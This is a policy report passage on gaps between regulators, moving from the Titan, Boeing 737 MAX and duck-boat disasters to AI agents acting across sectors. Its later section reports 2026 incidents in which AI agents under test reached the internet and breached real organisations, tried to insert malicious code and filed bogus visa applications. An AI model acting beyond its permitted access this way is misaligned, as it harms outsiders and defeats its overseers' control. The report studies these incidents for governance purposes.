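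Of these cases, this one gives the strongest evidence that a gap between agencies was a cause. The hazard was known, two agencies each had part of the responsibility, and the warning got lost between them five years before the deaths. A single office responsible for both the complaint and the vessel would have had more reason to ask whether the "specialists" were really passengers.

There are still reasons for caution. The Coast Guard was investigating an area of its own responsibility, and agencies are more comfortable blaming unclear rules than a neglected complaint, though its board reported both. The NTSB, which had no regulatory record to defend, also concluded in 2025 that existing rules and voluntary guidance were not enough to make OceanGate follow industry standards. A single American regulator might also have failed, since a company determined to avoid inspection could have registered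 its submersible abroad. The Coast Guard board recommended certificates for all American commercial submersibles, an end to the research category for them and a clearer agreement with OSHA. It also recommended new international requirements, which would address the risk of registration abroad.

### One regulator and 346 deaths

The FAA alone certified the design of the Boeing 737 MAX in the United States, and it had a clear duty to judge whether the aircraft was safe. Boeing had added software called MCAS, which could push the nose down automatically. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, and when that sensor gave false readings, it pushed the nose down repeatedly. Lion Air Flight 610 crashed in October 2018, killing 189 people, and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed in March 2019, killing 157.

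The FAA was clearly responsible for certifying the Boeing 737 MAX, but it had delegated much of the work to Boeing's own employees. In October 2019, an international panel of aviation authorities reported that the agency had not known enough about the MCAS flight-control software to assess it independently. The Department of Transportation's inspector general found in 2020 that Boeing had greatly increased how far the software could move the tail during development. The FAA's flight-test staff knew about the change, but key certification engineers and the officials who approved pilot training told the inspector general they did not.

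That is the *missing information* gap inside a single agency. Merging two regulators does not make their staff share what they know, and the old boundary between them may persist inside the larger agency.

The FAA also failed to act decisively once it had information. After the first crash, it told pilots how to respond to the fault and estimated that without a fix there might be about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet, but it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. After the second crash, on 10 March, China grounded the MAX the next day, European regulators did so on 12 March, and the FAA on 13 March. Overlapping oversight by other countries therefore brought a faster response than the FAA's, although foreign regulators had relied heavily on the FAA's approval when they first accepted the aircraft.

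Clear jurisdiction did make it easier to hold someone to account. In September 2020, the House transportation committee could name the FAA's "grossly insufficient oversight" as a cause, and Congress tightened the certification law that December. After the Seattle crash, by contrast, regulators each dealt with their own part of the failure. NHTSA penalised the builder, Washington State fined the operator $308,000, about half of it suspended, and FMCSA sought another $10,890 from the operator.

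### Why accidents cannot show how often gaps do harm

All these cases are known because people died and governments paid for long investigations. Machines that had several regulators and never hurt anyone do not get such investigations, so readers can learn from accident reports how a gap leads to harm, but not how often this happens.

Suppose there are 1,000 kinds of machine, 800 of which have more than one regulator, and each kind has a 1% chance of a disaster within ten years, regardless of how many regulators it has. About ten disasters would follow, about eight of them under divided oversight. Someone who read only the ten reports would find divided oversight in most of them and might well blame it, although it made no difference.

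If divided oversight instead doubles the risk, the 800 machines have 16 disasters and the other 200 have two, so the share of disasters involving divided oversight rises from 80% to 89%. A handful of cases is too few to distinguish these possibilities. Four disasters picked at random would all involve divided oversight about 41% of the time if it had no effect on risk, and 62% of the time if it doubled the risk. The four accidents described here are even weaker evidence, because they were chosen for having shared oversight.

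To measure the effect of divided oversight, researchers would need accident rates for similar machines under one regulator and under several. The National Academies came closest to this comparison with its data on duck boats. Duck boats accounted for 32 of the 83 deaths (39%) in the small passenger vessel accidents that the NTSB investigated between 1995 and 2021, although they made up only about 2% of the inspected fleet in 2020. These figures are strong evidence that duck boats are dangerous, but they provide little evidence about divided oversight, because duck boats differ from other tour boats in their low sides and open hulls as well as in their number of regulators. The 32 deaths also come from only three accidents, and the duck boat fleet was larger in earlier years.

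Wisconsin might offer a better comparison. Its 130 to 150 ducks operate under state rules, without Coast Guard certificates, and in early 2021 they outnumbered the 58 ducks with certificates. But the National Academies' count covers only Coast Guard-inspected vessels, so it would have missed any fatal sinking in Wisconsin. A fair comparison would also need the number of trips and passengers for each fleet.

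Near misses could also help, since they are more common than disasters and less distorted by death tolls. In June 2015, Stretch Duck 7 entered the water too fast with 34 passengers aboard. Water got into the engine intakes and the boat lost power. Nobody was hurt, and the company reported the incident to the Coast Guard. Three years later, the same boat sank after water came in through the bow.

Investigators work backwards from the outcome, which makes warnings like this one look clearer than they did at the time. In his statement on the Branson sinking, NTSB vice chairman Bruce Landsberg acknowledged the problem of hindsight but still considered the accident predictable. The NTSB also wanted to interview the captain and the manager who had sent the boat to the lake first, but could not because federal prosecutors were conducting a criminal inquiry at the same time.

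## Which regulators cover an AI agent that acts in several sectors?

Several regulators cover such an agent, each for part of what it does. In Britain, the EU and the United States, nearly every step an agent takes when it reads a file, orders goods or pays a bill falls under some regulator's authority. No regulator has a clear duty to look at the steps together, and lawyers disagree about how much that matters.

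By late 2026, companies were selling consumer agents that browse the web, send email and buy things through the user's connected accounts. Firms also use agents to process refunds, pay invoices and sift job applications. Because an agent carries out many steps by itself, a single request, such as "sort out Mum's prescriptions", can lead it in under a minute to act in areas covered by several regulators.

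### An agent that runs a parent's affairs

Suppose a woman sets up an agent to help her 82-year-old mother, who has agreed to it. The agent can read the mother's medical records, reorder her medicine, pay from her bank account and message her pharmacy. In Britain the pharmacy would have to be private, because people over 60 do not pay for NHS prescriptions.

The mother used to take two 10 mg tablets a day. Her doctor has switched her to one 20 mg tablet, but her records still list both doses. The agent combines them and concludes that she takes two 20 mg tablets a day, so a pack of 28 would last only two weeks. It orders two packs, pays for each separately and messages the pharmacy to explain that she needs both. Her repeat prescription has enough supplies left, so the pharmacy sends them. Each pack costs 90 in the local currency and the account holds 150, so the second payment overdraws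 it by 30.

The table gives the main law and regulator for each step. General contract and negligence law also applies throughout, but courts enforce it.

| Step | Britain | EU | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the records | UK GDPR (data protection); Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) | GDPR; national data protection authorities | HIPAA (health privacy) at the clinic, Department of Health and Human Services; then the FTC Act, Federal Trade Commission (FTC) |
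| Works out the dose | Device rules, if they apply; Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) | Medical Device Regulation, if it applies; national authorities | Device law, if it applies; Food and Drug Administration |
| Orders the medicine | Medicines and pharmacy law; MHRA and General Pharmaceutical Council | National pharmacy law; national regulators | State pharmacy law; state boards |
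| Messages the pharmacy | UK GDPR; ICO | GDPR, ePrivacy Directive and AI Act; national authorities | FTC Act; FTC |
| Pays | Payment Services Regulations; Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) | National law under the payment services directive; financial supervisors | Electronic Fund Transfer Act; Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and bank regulators |
| Overdraws the account | Consumer credit rules; FCA | National credit law; national authorities | Overdraft rules under the same Act; same regulators |
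| Company sells the agent | Consumer law; Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) | Consumer law; national authorities | FTC Act and state law; FTC and state attorneys general |

In the United States, HIPAA binds clinics, insurers and their contractors. When a patient has her records sent to an app she has chosen, HIPAA generally stops protecting that copy, and the FTC can regulate the app under its broader power over unfair and deceptive practices. HIPAA therefore applies only to healthcare agents working for the organizations it binds, though Forkast's *What is agent compliance* lists it as a law that healthcare agents must follow.

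The refund rules fit this payment poorly. Banks must usually refund payments that the customer did not authorise, but the mother let the agent pay, so her bank would probably treat the second payment as an authorised mistake. American law also excludes from refunds any transfers by a "person" to whom the customer gave access, until she tells the bank to stop them. Whether software counts as such a person is unsettled.

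Two safeguards might have stopped the harm. In the United States, a bank needs a customer's consent before it can charge overdraft fees on one-off debit card purchases, so without that consent it would usually decline the second payment. In all three places, pharmacists have a professional duty to check orders before they go out. A double order should prompt a phone call, but the agent has already explained it in its message.

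If an AI agent misreads a dose and nobody stops it, each British regulator might later look at its own step and find little wrong. The FCA would see a payment that the customer had allowed, and the General Pharmaceutical Council would see a valid prescription. The ICO probably has the best chance of reaching the original mistake, because a misread dose is inaccurate personal data and data protection law requires accuracy. But the ICO does not regulate pharmacists' checks or bank lending.

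Only the company that runs the agent could reconstruct the chain, and only if it logged each step. Even then, the log would end where the pharmacy's own software took over. Under the five-part test, the gap is *missing information*, because regulators have power over almost every step but lack the information to connect them. It would become a *failed handoff* if two regulators learned of the error and each left it to the other.

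### Four British regulators in one forum

Britain has no general AI statute and leaves AI to its existing regulators. Four of them coordinate through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF): the ICO, the FCA, the CMA and Ofcom, the communications regulator. The DRCF's *The Future of Agentic AI* (31 March 2026) sets out how their powers apply to agents.

The paper draws on desk research, workshops among the four regulators and responses to a public call for views. According to Digital Watch's *The future of agentic AI*, it also considers four scenarios that differ in how capable agents are and how widely people use them. In one, "just good enough to be everywhere", agents with serious limitations are used across the economy. Digital Watch describes this scenario as the most acute near-term risk.

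The paper sorts AI services into five levels of autonomy:

- a *tool* does only what the user asks at that moment, such as summarising a document
- an *assistant* plans a few steps and proposes actions, but leaves the user to carry them out
- an *operator* completes a limited task from start to finish once the user authorises it, such as filing an expense claim
- a *collaborator* starts and coordinates work without constant prompting, but needs a person's approval for high-impact decisions
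- an *autonomous actor* makes decisions and manages resources with little human help

The levels have no legal force. The care agent would be an operator if the daughter told it when to reorder, and closer to a collaborator if it tracked the supply and reordered on its own. In March 2026 the regulators considered the top two levels mostly theoretical, but companies have since begun selling consumer agents that act without being asked.

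The regulators' main example is a large retailer's customer assistant, which can recommend products, arrange deliveries and issue refunds. It could concern all four regulators at once. The ICO would be interested if the assistant made automated decisions about credit or loyalty discounts, and the FCA if it recommended store credit or insurance. If it searched more than one website, it might count as a search engine under the Online Safety Act, which Ofcom enforces. The CMA would be interested if it blocked refunds or steered shoppers away from rivals' offers.

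All four regulators agreed that agents "do not fall outside existing UK regimes". This claim is narrower than saying that existing rules control every harm an agent might cause. They also said the paper was meant to encourage debate and did not indicate policy.

The forum has a more basic limitation for the care agent, because the harm began with a misread dose and neither the MHRA nor the General Pharmaceutical Council is a member. Three of its four members, the ICO, the FCA and the CMA, have a part in the example, and the fourth, Ofcom, might too if the agent compared prices across pharmacies' websites. The paper includes only risks that these four are mandated and well placed to address, so it was unlikely to cover a gap between financial and health regulators.

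They did identify two problems that the care agent would share. One is "action bundling", in which an agent compares products, accepts terms, pays and shares data so quickly that the user never experiences these as separate decisions. The other is "many hands", in which responsibility is split among the company that built the AI model, the company that turned it into a product and the deployer. They expected consumers to find it harder to know which organisation to complain to.

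Firms that took part in the forum's work asked for more coordination, including consistent rules across a customer's whole journey and a clear "issuer of record" responsible when something goes wrong (DRCF, 2026). They also suggested that an agent's authority should end when its task is done, such as when a customer has secured a mortgage. That would not work well for repeat prescriptions, because the task has no natural end.

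The law firm Ashurst raised the opposite worry, overlap, in *Exploring risk and regulatory remits in the emerging landscape of agentic AI*. If a payment agent used personal data to commit fraud on a streaming service, all four regulators could have a case, and firms would not know which regulator would act first or whether the regulators' expectations would agree.

The CMA has gone further than the joint paper by issuing guidance for businesses that use agents, which Lewis Silkin's *The DRCF's quiet warning to businesses on agentic AI* (2026) dates to 9 March 2026. According to Reed Smith's *Regulators turn their attention to agentic AI*, a trader whose agent breaks consumer law must fix the problem promptly, especially if the agent may be dealing with vulnerable people. The guidance fits a retailer's assistant better than the care agent, which acts for a consumer rather than a shop. But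 the company that sells the care agent is also a trader, and British law requires it to supply a service of adequate quality.

Britain's data protection law also changed in February 2026. Digital Watch reports that a more permissive system of safeguards replaced a near-ban on fully automated decisions about people. The law still sets tighter limits on significant decisions that rely on health data. Ordering medicine based on someone's records relies on health data, but it is debatable whether a single order is significant enough for those limits to apply.

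### The EU's AI Act

The EU has a general AI statute, the AI Act, which regulates AI systems according to how risky their uses are but does not define an agent. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) compares the Act, related EU laws and the draft technical standards as they stood in January 2026 to find out which rules apply to agents. It sorts agents into nine types by use and lists what each type does, which outside systems it connects to and which laws those actions trigger.

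Under the EU AI Act, the legal duties depend on an agent's effects and hardly at all on its design. An agent that screens job applications is "high-risk", and its provider must manage risks, keep logs, allow for human oversight and assess the system before selling it. If the same technology summarises meeting notes, the Act mainly requires the provider to disclose the use of AI.

The care agent falls between two of the nine types. As a *clinical* agent it would be a medical device and high-risk, while as a *personal assistant* it would mainly face the Act's transparency duties and data protection law. Which type applies depends largely on the purpose its maker states, so a company that advertises help with "household admin" could avoid the stricter rules even if families use the product to manage medicines. NHTSA and the maker of the Seattle duck had a similar problem, since neither had settled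 whether a duck was a motor vehicle.

Lawmakers have also delayed the stricter duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026, *Regulating AI Agents*). The later date applies to medical devices. The duty to tell people that they are dealing with an AI has applied since August 2026.

If the care agent counts only as a personal assistant, EU law may not require its maker to show in advance that it is safe. Nannini and colleagues think the General Product Safety Regulation probably excludes software sold on its own, because lawmakers left software out of its definition of a product but included it in the new product liability rules they were writing at about the same time. The Cyber Resilience Act covers software, but it deals with security from attack, and the care agent misread a dose without any attacker. An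 authority or court could read the safety regulation more broadly, but if Nannini and colleagues are right, this is a *no power* gap.

The Act's definition of a deployer leaves another gap in this example because it excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes. It is sensible that the daughter has no duties as a deployer, but no one else has them either. A care home that used the same agent for its residents would be a deployer.

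In guidance from February 2026, summarised by Nannini and colleagues, Spain's data protection authority advised that an agent should not do all three of the following without human oversight: process untrusted input, access sensitive data and take actions that affect people. The care agent does all three, because it reads messages from outside, sees medical records and spends money. If the daughter had to approve the order, she might ask why her mother needed two packs. But if she gets several such requests a day, she may start approving them without reading them, a habit the British regulators call "consent fatigue".

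Gardhouse and colleagues examined how the Act handles poor performance, misuse, privacy, fairness and oversight. They consider it a poor fit for agents because lawmakers assumed that systems have clear boundaries and fairly stable risks once on sale. They open with a vending-machine business that an AI agent ran at a loss through many small, odd decisions, none disastrous by itself. They also found that dividing enforcement between national authorities and the EU's AI Office makes it harder to tell who should step in. Broadly, the AI Office supervises general-purpose models, and national authorities supervise the products built on them. If the care agent misread the dose because of a flaw in the underlying model, a national authority might receive the complaint while the AI Office had better information about the cause.

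### Sector rules in the United States

No federal statute gives an American agency broad authority over AI, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Its two options for Congress are to rely on agencies' existing powers or to create new ones that apply across sectors. For now, an agent's duties depend on the sector it acts in, so the care agent is subject to federal law on payments and state law on pharmacies.

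By March 2026, the CMA and the Spanish authority had both issued guidance specifically on autonomous agents, contrary to Forkast's claim that no major jurisdiction had done so. Forkast bases its argument for an "agent-shaped gap" on that claim and cites the Congressional Research Service in support. The Service's brief on agents, *Agentic Artificial Intelligence and Cyberattacks* (2026), is weak evidence for a gap in consumer protection because it covers military uses and hacking. Its statement that there was no known official guidance on agentic AI comes from a Defense Department information centre. Legis1's summary of a version updated in July also describes a document about cyberattacks.

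### Scoring six regimes

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, an October 2026 preprint by Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, tries to quantify the gap by scoring six regimes. Four are the EU's AI Act, India's data protection law, China's rules, and American federal and state law. The other two are voluntary standards, the risk framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the international management standard ISO/IEC 42001.

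They divided AI into eight layers. The first four (source data, retrieval, model and output) are the older ones that most AI law was written for. They treated the other four (memory, agent, action and feedback) as agentic. For each regime and layer they gave a score from 0 to 3:

- 0 if no provision reaches the layer
- 1 if only indirect rules or voluntary guidance reach it
- 2 if a general duty reaches it
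- 3 if a specific, enforceable duty targets it

The average score was 1.9 for the older layers and 1.0 for the agentic ones. The table gives the published scores by layer and shows where each layer appears in the care example.

| Layer | Average score | In the care example |
|---|---|---|
| Source data | 2.3 | The medical records |
| Retrieval | 1.2 | Fetching the old and new prescriptions |
| Model | 2.3 | Interpreting them as two 20 mg tablets |
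| Output | 1.7 | The draft order |
| Memory | 1.0 | The stored belief that she takes two a day |
| Agent | 0.3 | Deciding to order and which accounts to use |
| Action | 0.8 | The order and the payments |
| Feedback | 1.7 | Using the new pharmacy record next time |

Although the average score is 1.0, the rules are thin where an agent differs most from a chatbot. The agent and action layers together average only 0.6. On the agent layer, all four legal regimes score zero and the two voluntary standards score 1.

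Darapaneni and colleagues call the scores their own reading of the rules, and one choice looks inconsistent. By their scale, voluntary guidance should score at most 1, but they gave NIST's voluntary framework 3 for both model and output. The older layers still average higher than the agentic ones if both standards are capped at 1 (1.5 versus 0.9) or left out (1.8 versus 0.8). The averages are rough in any case, because the step from 0 to 1 may not matter as much as the step from 2 to 3.

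An agent with a low score may still be subject to the law. The study largely concerns rules on AI and data, and Darapaneni and colleagues found that health, finance and legal regulation often reaches further because it already governed the decision before anyone automated it. Payment and pharmacy law would still apply to the care agent, whatever the score for its agent layer. The study does not cover Britain.

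Their test for a gap is more useful than the averages. They call a system "compliant yet ungoverned" at a layer if it meets every applicable rule, no rule imposes a duty specific to that layer, and a harm could start there that those rules would neither prevent nor record. Their invented example is a system that reads chest X-rays at an Indian clinic and is allowed to order follow-up tests without a doctor. It retrieves a note that the patient declines further testing, but books a follow-up anyway. They say the system could do this while meeting every Indian rule, and nobody would have to record the mistake.

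### Do existing duties reach the whole chain?

The argument that existing law is enough is that banks, pharmacists and companies have the same duties whichever tools they use. An American lender must give specific reasons for refusing credit, whether a clerk or a model made the decision. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal held an airline responsible for its chatbot's wrong advice to a passenger. American state law has also long allowed automated systems to form binding contracts that no person has reviewed.

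On this view, somebody is answerable for the care agent's mistake wherever the harm ends up. The company sold a service that misread a dose, so the mother can claim against it for poor quality or carelessness. The prospect of such claims gives the company a reason to check the whole chain of actions, which it is best placed to see. The pharmacist and the bank can also stop the chain without understanding it. A pharmacist, for example, can question an order without knowing why it is wrong.

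A special law for agents could make things worse. Lawmakers would have to define an agent, and the definition might be out of date within a few years. Nannini and colleagues think the EU deliberately avoided this problem by defining AI systems by what they do. A new agency would add another boundary for agents to cross, and its rules might conflict with those of existing regulators. In February 2026, data protection authorities in Spain and the Netherlands stated, without needing any new law, that the organisation using an agent remains responsible for it.

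Critics reply that each of these duties applies to one party or one step, while an agent can cause harm by combining steps. The mother allowed access to her records, the prescription was valid and the bank processed an authorised payment, but nobody had to assess the risks of letting one system handle all three.

This can happen even when every part meets a high standard. If a hypothetical agent takes five steps and gets each one right 99% of the time, it completes the whole task correctly only about 95% of the time (0.99^5), assuming that errors are independent and nobody catches them. Each regulator might be content with 99% on its own step, even though about one task in 20 would go wrong. A pharmacist who stopped nine out of ten bad orders would improve the result considerably.

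Delegation between systems is harder to fit into existing law. Suppose the pharmacy also uses an agent, and the two agents resolve the double order between them. Darapaneni and colleagues point out that the AI Act assigns duties to the provider of each system, but a chain of systems from different companies has no provider. Nobody has to assess the combination, and no article of the Act covers how one system passes authority to another. Each company could show that its own agent had followed its instructions, and the daughter would then have to prove which agent caused the harm, using logs she does not hold.

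A dispute over £30 is also unlikely to reach a court or interest a regulator. Buzbee's theory of the regulatory commons predicts that regulators will neglect this kind of harm, because it is spread over many households and each regulator sees only a small part of it. If the same error affected 100,000 customers, the total would be £3 million, but the FCA would see scattered overdrafts and the General Pharmaceutical Council would see a few surplus packs of tablets.

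Both positions rest mainly on readings of statutes, because courts have decided few cases about agents. The evidence favours the first position on responsibility after the event, since a company will usually be responsible for the mistake under existing law. Proving that responsibility may be difficult when several agents are involved. The critics are more convincing on prevention. For a consumer agent that is neither a medical device nor otherwise high-risk, a regulator has few ways to require a check on the whole chain before someone gets hurt.

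Under the EU's new product liability rules, whether someone can claim compensation can depend on the kind of harm an agent's mistake ends up causing. From 9 December 2026 the rules will cover software newly placed on the market, and injured people will not have to prove that the maker was careless. Nannini and colleagues illustrate the rules with a client who loses money on an agent's bad financial advice, but the rules do not cover purely financial loss. They compensate for injury, damaged property and lost data. The mother could therefore claim under them if she took the double dose and fell ill, but if she noticed the mistake and was left only with an overdraft and a spare pack of tablets, she would have to rely on ordinary contract or consumer law.

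## Does the comparison with rockets, drones and trucks hold for AI agents?

The comparison holds only in part. AI agents lack most of the features that help officials track vehicles, so regulators often learn about problems late and can rarely require checks beforehand. But the firm that runs an agent has legal duties almost wherever the agent acts, so moving between jurisdictions does not put the agent outside the law.

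### What regulators know about a vehicle

| Feature | Rockets, drones and trucks | AI agents | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | In one place at a time, which usually settles whose rules apply | Software on one set of computers that acts on others | No border crossing tells officials that a case is theirs |
| Registration | Launch licence, drone identification number or number plate | None in general use | A stranger cannot look up whose agent it is |
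| Operator on record | Launch company, drone operator or trucking company | Usually an account holder, known only to a supplier | Officials need a company's help to find the operator |
| Licence | Before a launch and most long drone flights; varies by state for trucks | Rarely needed | Officials seldom see a safety assessment before use |
| Accident investigator | NTSB, FAA or Coast Guard | No standing body | The developer usually investigates itself |

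Vehicles have these features only because legislators required them. Nobody had registered or certified the Titan submersible, and no federal official tests the software that drives a truck. Even a registered machine can be hard to trace. A Houston news site blamed Amazon for drones that probably belonged to Wing.

AI agents most resemble vehicles in having an operator. Somebody usually pays an AI company or a cloud provider to run the agent, and that supplier knows the customer's name. The exception is a person who runs an open-weight model, which anyone can download, on their own computer.

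Payment firms have begun to give agents a limited form of registration. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, describes a Mastercard service that started in Australia in January 2026. When an agent buys something, the shop, its bank and the cardholder's bank can tell that the agent made the purchase, not the cardholder. A card network can arrange this because it sets the terms for everyone who uses its cards.

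Technical standards exist for AI agents' credentials, but no widely trusted body issues them on the open internet. Credentials are also hard to withdraw, because an issuer has no reliable way to notify everyone who might check them. Issuers get around this by making credentials expire quickly, which suits an agent that runs for an hour better than one that runs for months.

### Copies, speed and borders

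Many copies of one agent can share the same flaw. If 1,000 clerks each have an independent 1% chance of misreading a certain form, about ten will misread it, and the number will almost always be between two and 20. If a company replaces them with 1,000 copies of one agent, and the shared software has a 1% chance of misreading the form, the average is still ten, but either all the copies will misread it or none will. An inspector used to seeing a few mistakes at a time might see none for years and then 1,000 in a day.

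Real copies of a model differ more than this, because firms give them different instructions. Vehicles can also share a fault, as every Boeing 737 MAX did when it carried the same faulty software. The important difference is that aviation authorities knew where those aircraft were and could ground them, whereas nobody has a list of where the copies of a downloaded model are.

Agents also act faster than officials can respond. Reid and colleagues point out that a failure can spread through a system before a person can step in, and that reviewers who approve actions one by one cannot keep up. They recommend building limits into the system's operation. The FAA faced a milder version of this problem with falling rocket debris, but it had mapped the danger area in advance.

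Unlike a truck, which is in one state at a time, an AI agent can act in several countries at once. A firm may therefore have to report one mistake to several governments, each with its own definition of an incident and its own deadline.

### Chains of agents from different firms

An organisation that runs every agent in a system can inspect all of them and switch them off. Reid and colleagues contrast this with a shared marketplace, where several organisations accept common rules, and the open internet, where agents deal with strangers and have no common rules unless both sides agree to some.

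One of their examples shows how control weakens even in a marketplace. A company authorises its agent to spend up to $20,000 on servers, then realises that it meant $10,000 and lowers the limit. The agent, which checked its limit only at the start of a negotiation lasting several days, agrees with the seller's agent on a price above the new limit. The buyer made the mistake and cannot cancel the deal alone, so it has to use the marketplace's dispute process. There might be no such process on the open internet.

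Reid and colleagues list several gaps that no deployer can close by itself:

- Nobody can issue and withdraw identities for agents across the open internet.
- Nobody can stop a failure that is spreading across several companies' platforms. Each company can halt its own, but the companies have no forum for acting together, and it is unclear whether the law would protect one that triggered a wider halt.
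- Companies that discover an incident internally tend not to share what they learned.
- Some harms result from many reasonable actions by different agents, so there is no decisive contributor for a victim to sue.
- Nobody is placed to watch the whole population of agents for a dangerous concentration of capability.

These are gaps between firms, and they become regulatory gaps only if no public body can do what the firms cannot. Probably no public body can do so when a failure spreads across platforms. A financial regulator could order banks to stop their agents, but it could not give the same order to pharmacies and software hosts. Reid and colleagues suggest copying the circuit breakers that pause trading on stock markets. An exchange can pause trading because its trades pass through its own system, but agents on the open internet do not pass through any equivalent system.

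It is uncertain how soon this will matter. The firms that Reid and colleagues consulted in mid-2026 rarely connected agents to one another by design, and those that did usually had one agent pass the whole task to the next. The study analyzes what could go wrong, supported by laboratory work and a few early cases, but does not estimate how often such failures happen.

### Who dealt with the incidents of 2026

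On 28 July 2026, staff at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, noticed unusual data leaving their systems. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in 10 of the 122 runs of a hacking test had acted against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project, but a human maintainer rejected it. AISI found no resulting harm. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so they had not escaped.

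AISI stopped the tests within about an hour of the discovery, although the agents' activity had begun on 25 July. It ran its own investigation, published the results and said it intended to work with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, on an independent review. It also told the people affected and GitHub, which hosts the software project. GitHub confirmed that some of the actions had broken its terms of service and helped remove what the agent had left behind. In its account, AISI does not mention any regulator stepping in.

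No British regulator had a clear duty to do so. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) states that AISI "is not a regulator" and depends on companies' voluntary cooperation. It lists ten gaps in British powers over AI, including no mandatory incident reporting and no power to halt a deployment. An evaluator that causes an incident and then investigates it is in a similar position to the Coast Guard after the Titan disaster, except that the NTSB also examined the Titan.

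The chair of another Commons committee had already written to the government on 4 September to ask what reporting requirements existed (House of Commons, 2026, *AI safety and ARIA governance*). Three days later the AI minister, Narayan, told Parliament about funding for a government team to respond to agent incidents, but mentioned no duty on developers to report them (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial intelligence update*). By October the government was also planning changes to legislation, according to *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (Muncaster, 2026).

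The table covers four of the other incidents that companies disclosed, based on *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) and *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026).

| Incident | Who was told | Who investigated |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents left a test environment and breached Hugging Face, which hosts AI models | The EU's AI Office and the public | OpenAI, and METR with its agreement; the AI Office asked for information |
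| Anthropic's model reached the internet during tests and breached three organisations | The public | Anthropic; the AI Office asked for information |
| An OpenAI agent breached the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurer | The Australian government, a month after OpenAI found out | OpenAI |
| An Anthropic model under test submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the US State Department | The US government | Anthropic |

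In the Australian case, OpenAI sent its message to a general public inbox. It later apologised and said it should have shared early findings before finishing its own inquiry. Google took nearly two months to tell the public that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and disclosed it only after the *Wall Street Journal* asked.

Fischer and Presta found no US federal law that clearly required companies to report such incidents. California requires developers of the most advanced models to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. But state officials said the Hugging Face breach did not meet the threshold, according to GovAI's September policy brief, *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. From the start of 2027, laws in New York and Illinois will require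 reports within 72 hours, but they use essentially the same definition, so they probably wouldn't cover a similar breach either.

After Anthropic disclosed the visa applications, a new White House task force said that developers must report incidents immediately, although there was not yet a procedure for doing so. A few days later, the task force put a defence official in charge of designing one. Three federal agencies then published voluntary guidance on preparing for incidents.

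GovAI noted that the public had learned of the incidents from researchers, AI companies, victims and government testers. Under the five-part test, this is mainly *missing information*. It is also *power without duty* in the EU, where the law does not require any independent party to investigate.

### The EU's research exemption

The European Commission has the clearest power over these incidents. It gained the power to investigate and fine AI developers on 2 August 2026, a year after their duties under the AI Act began to apply and days after the Hugging Face breach became public, according to Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. Developers of the most powerful models must assess and reduce the risks their models pose, and report serious incidents to the AI Office.

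OpenAI notified the AI Office about Hugging Face, but Fischer and Presta consider it unclear whether the company had to. The Act defines a serious incident by its results, such as death, disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental rights or serious damage to property. The Commission's guidance adds cybersecurity breaches, but it is not binding.

OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information, Constantin (2026) reported in October in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. The requests cover security, outside evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models.

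Some lawyers think the Act does not apply. It excludes research, testing and development done before a system is on the market or in service, and both companies' incidents happened during tests. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presented the case as a test of whether the Act covers models that escape.

*EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny* explains that other EU law still applies to excluded research, and that the exclusion does not cover "testing in real-world conditions". Although an agent that attacks a real company during a test has reached the real world, the phrase fits such an accident poorly, because lawmakers had in mind planned trials with human participants and official approval. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) argues more generally that the exceptions do not protect everything researchers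 do.

According to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, people familiar with the Commission's plans suggested another way around the exclusion. They told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. On this view, the Commission would be enforcing the developer's duty to manage the risks of its models rather than regulating the test itself, and a test that attacks outsiders would be evidence that the developer had failed in that duty.

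This argument is strong if the model was already on sale when the company tested it, because the exclusion covers only work done before a model goes on sale. If the model was unreleased, the lawyers who defend the exclusion have the better reading of the text. The Act would then have a *no power* gap for unreleased models, though data protection and other EU laws would still apply.

Unlike lawmakers who exempt AI research, vehicle regulators control testing. The FAA licenses experimental rockets because a test flight may fail, and California let companies test heavy trucks only with a permit and a safety driver. Lawmakers could reasonably exempt AI research while they could assume that an unreleased model would harm nobody outside the laboratory. That assumption is unsafe for agents with internet access.

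On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or slip to January. The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales. Stanciuc reported on 6 December that a spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the replies. October accounts of an EU investigation refer to these requests, and the Commission had not announced formal proceedings.

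### The case against the comparison

Agents act through firms that are already regulated, and the general law on fraud, data and liability has no equivalent of the 12-mile line that limits the Coast Guard's power over foreign ships. OpenAI and Anthropic are both American companies, yet the EU's AI Office could demand their documents. Gardhouse and colleagues explain that the AI Act covers any provider that places a model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based, and systems whose output people use in the EU. Each country affected by an agent may therefore claim authority over the firm behind it, so overlap may be a more common problem than gaps.

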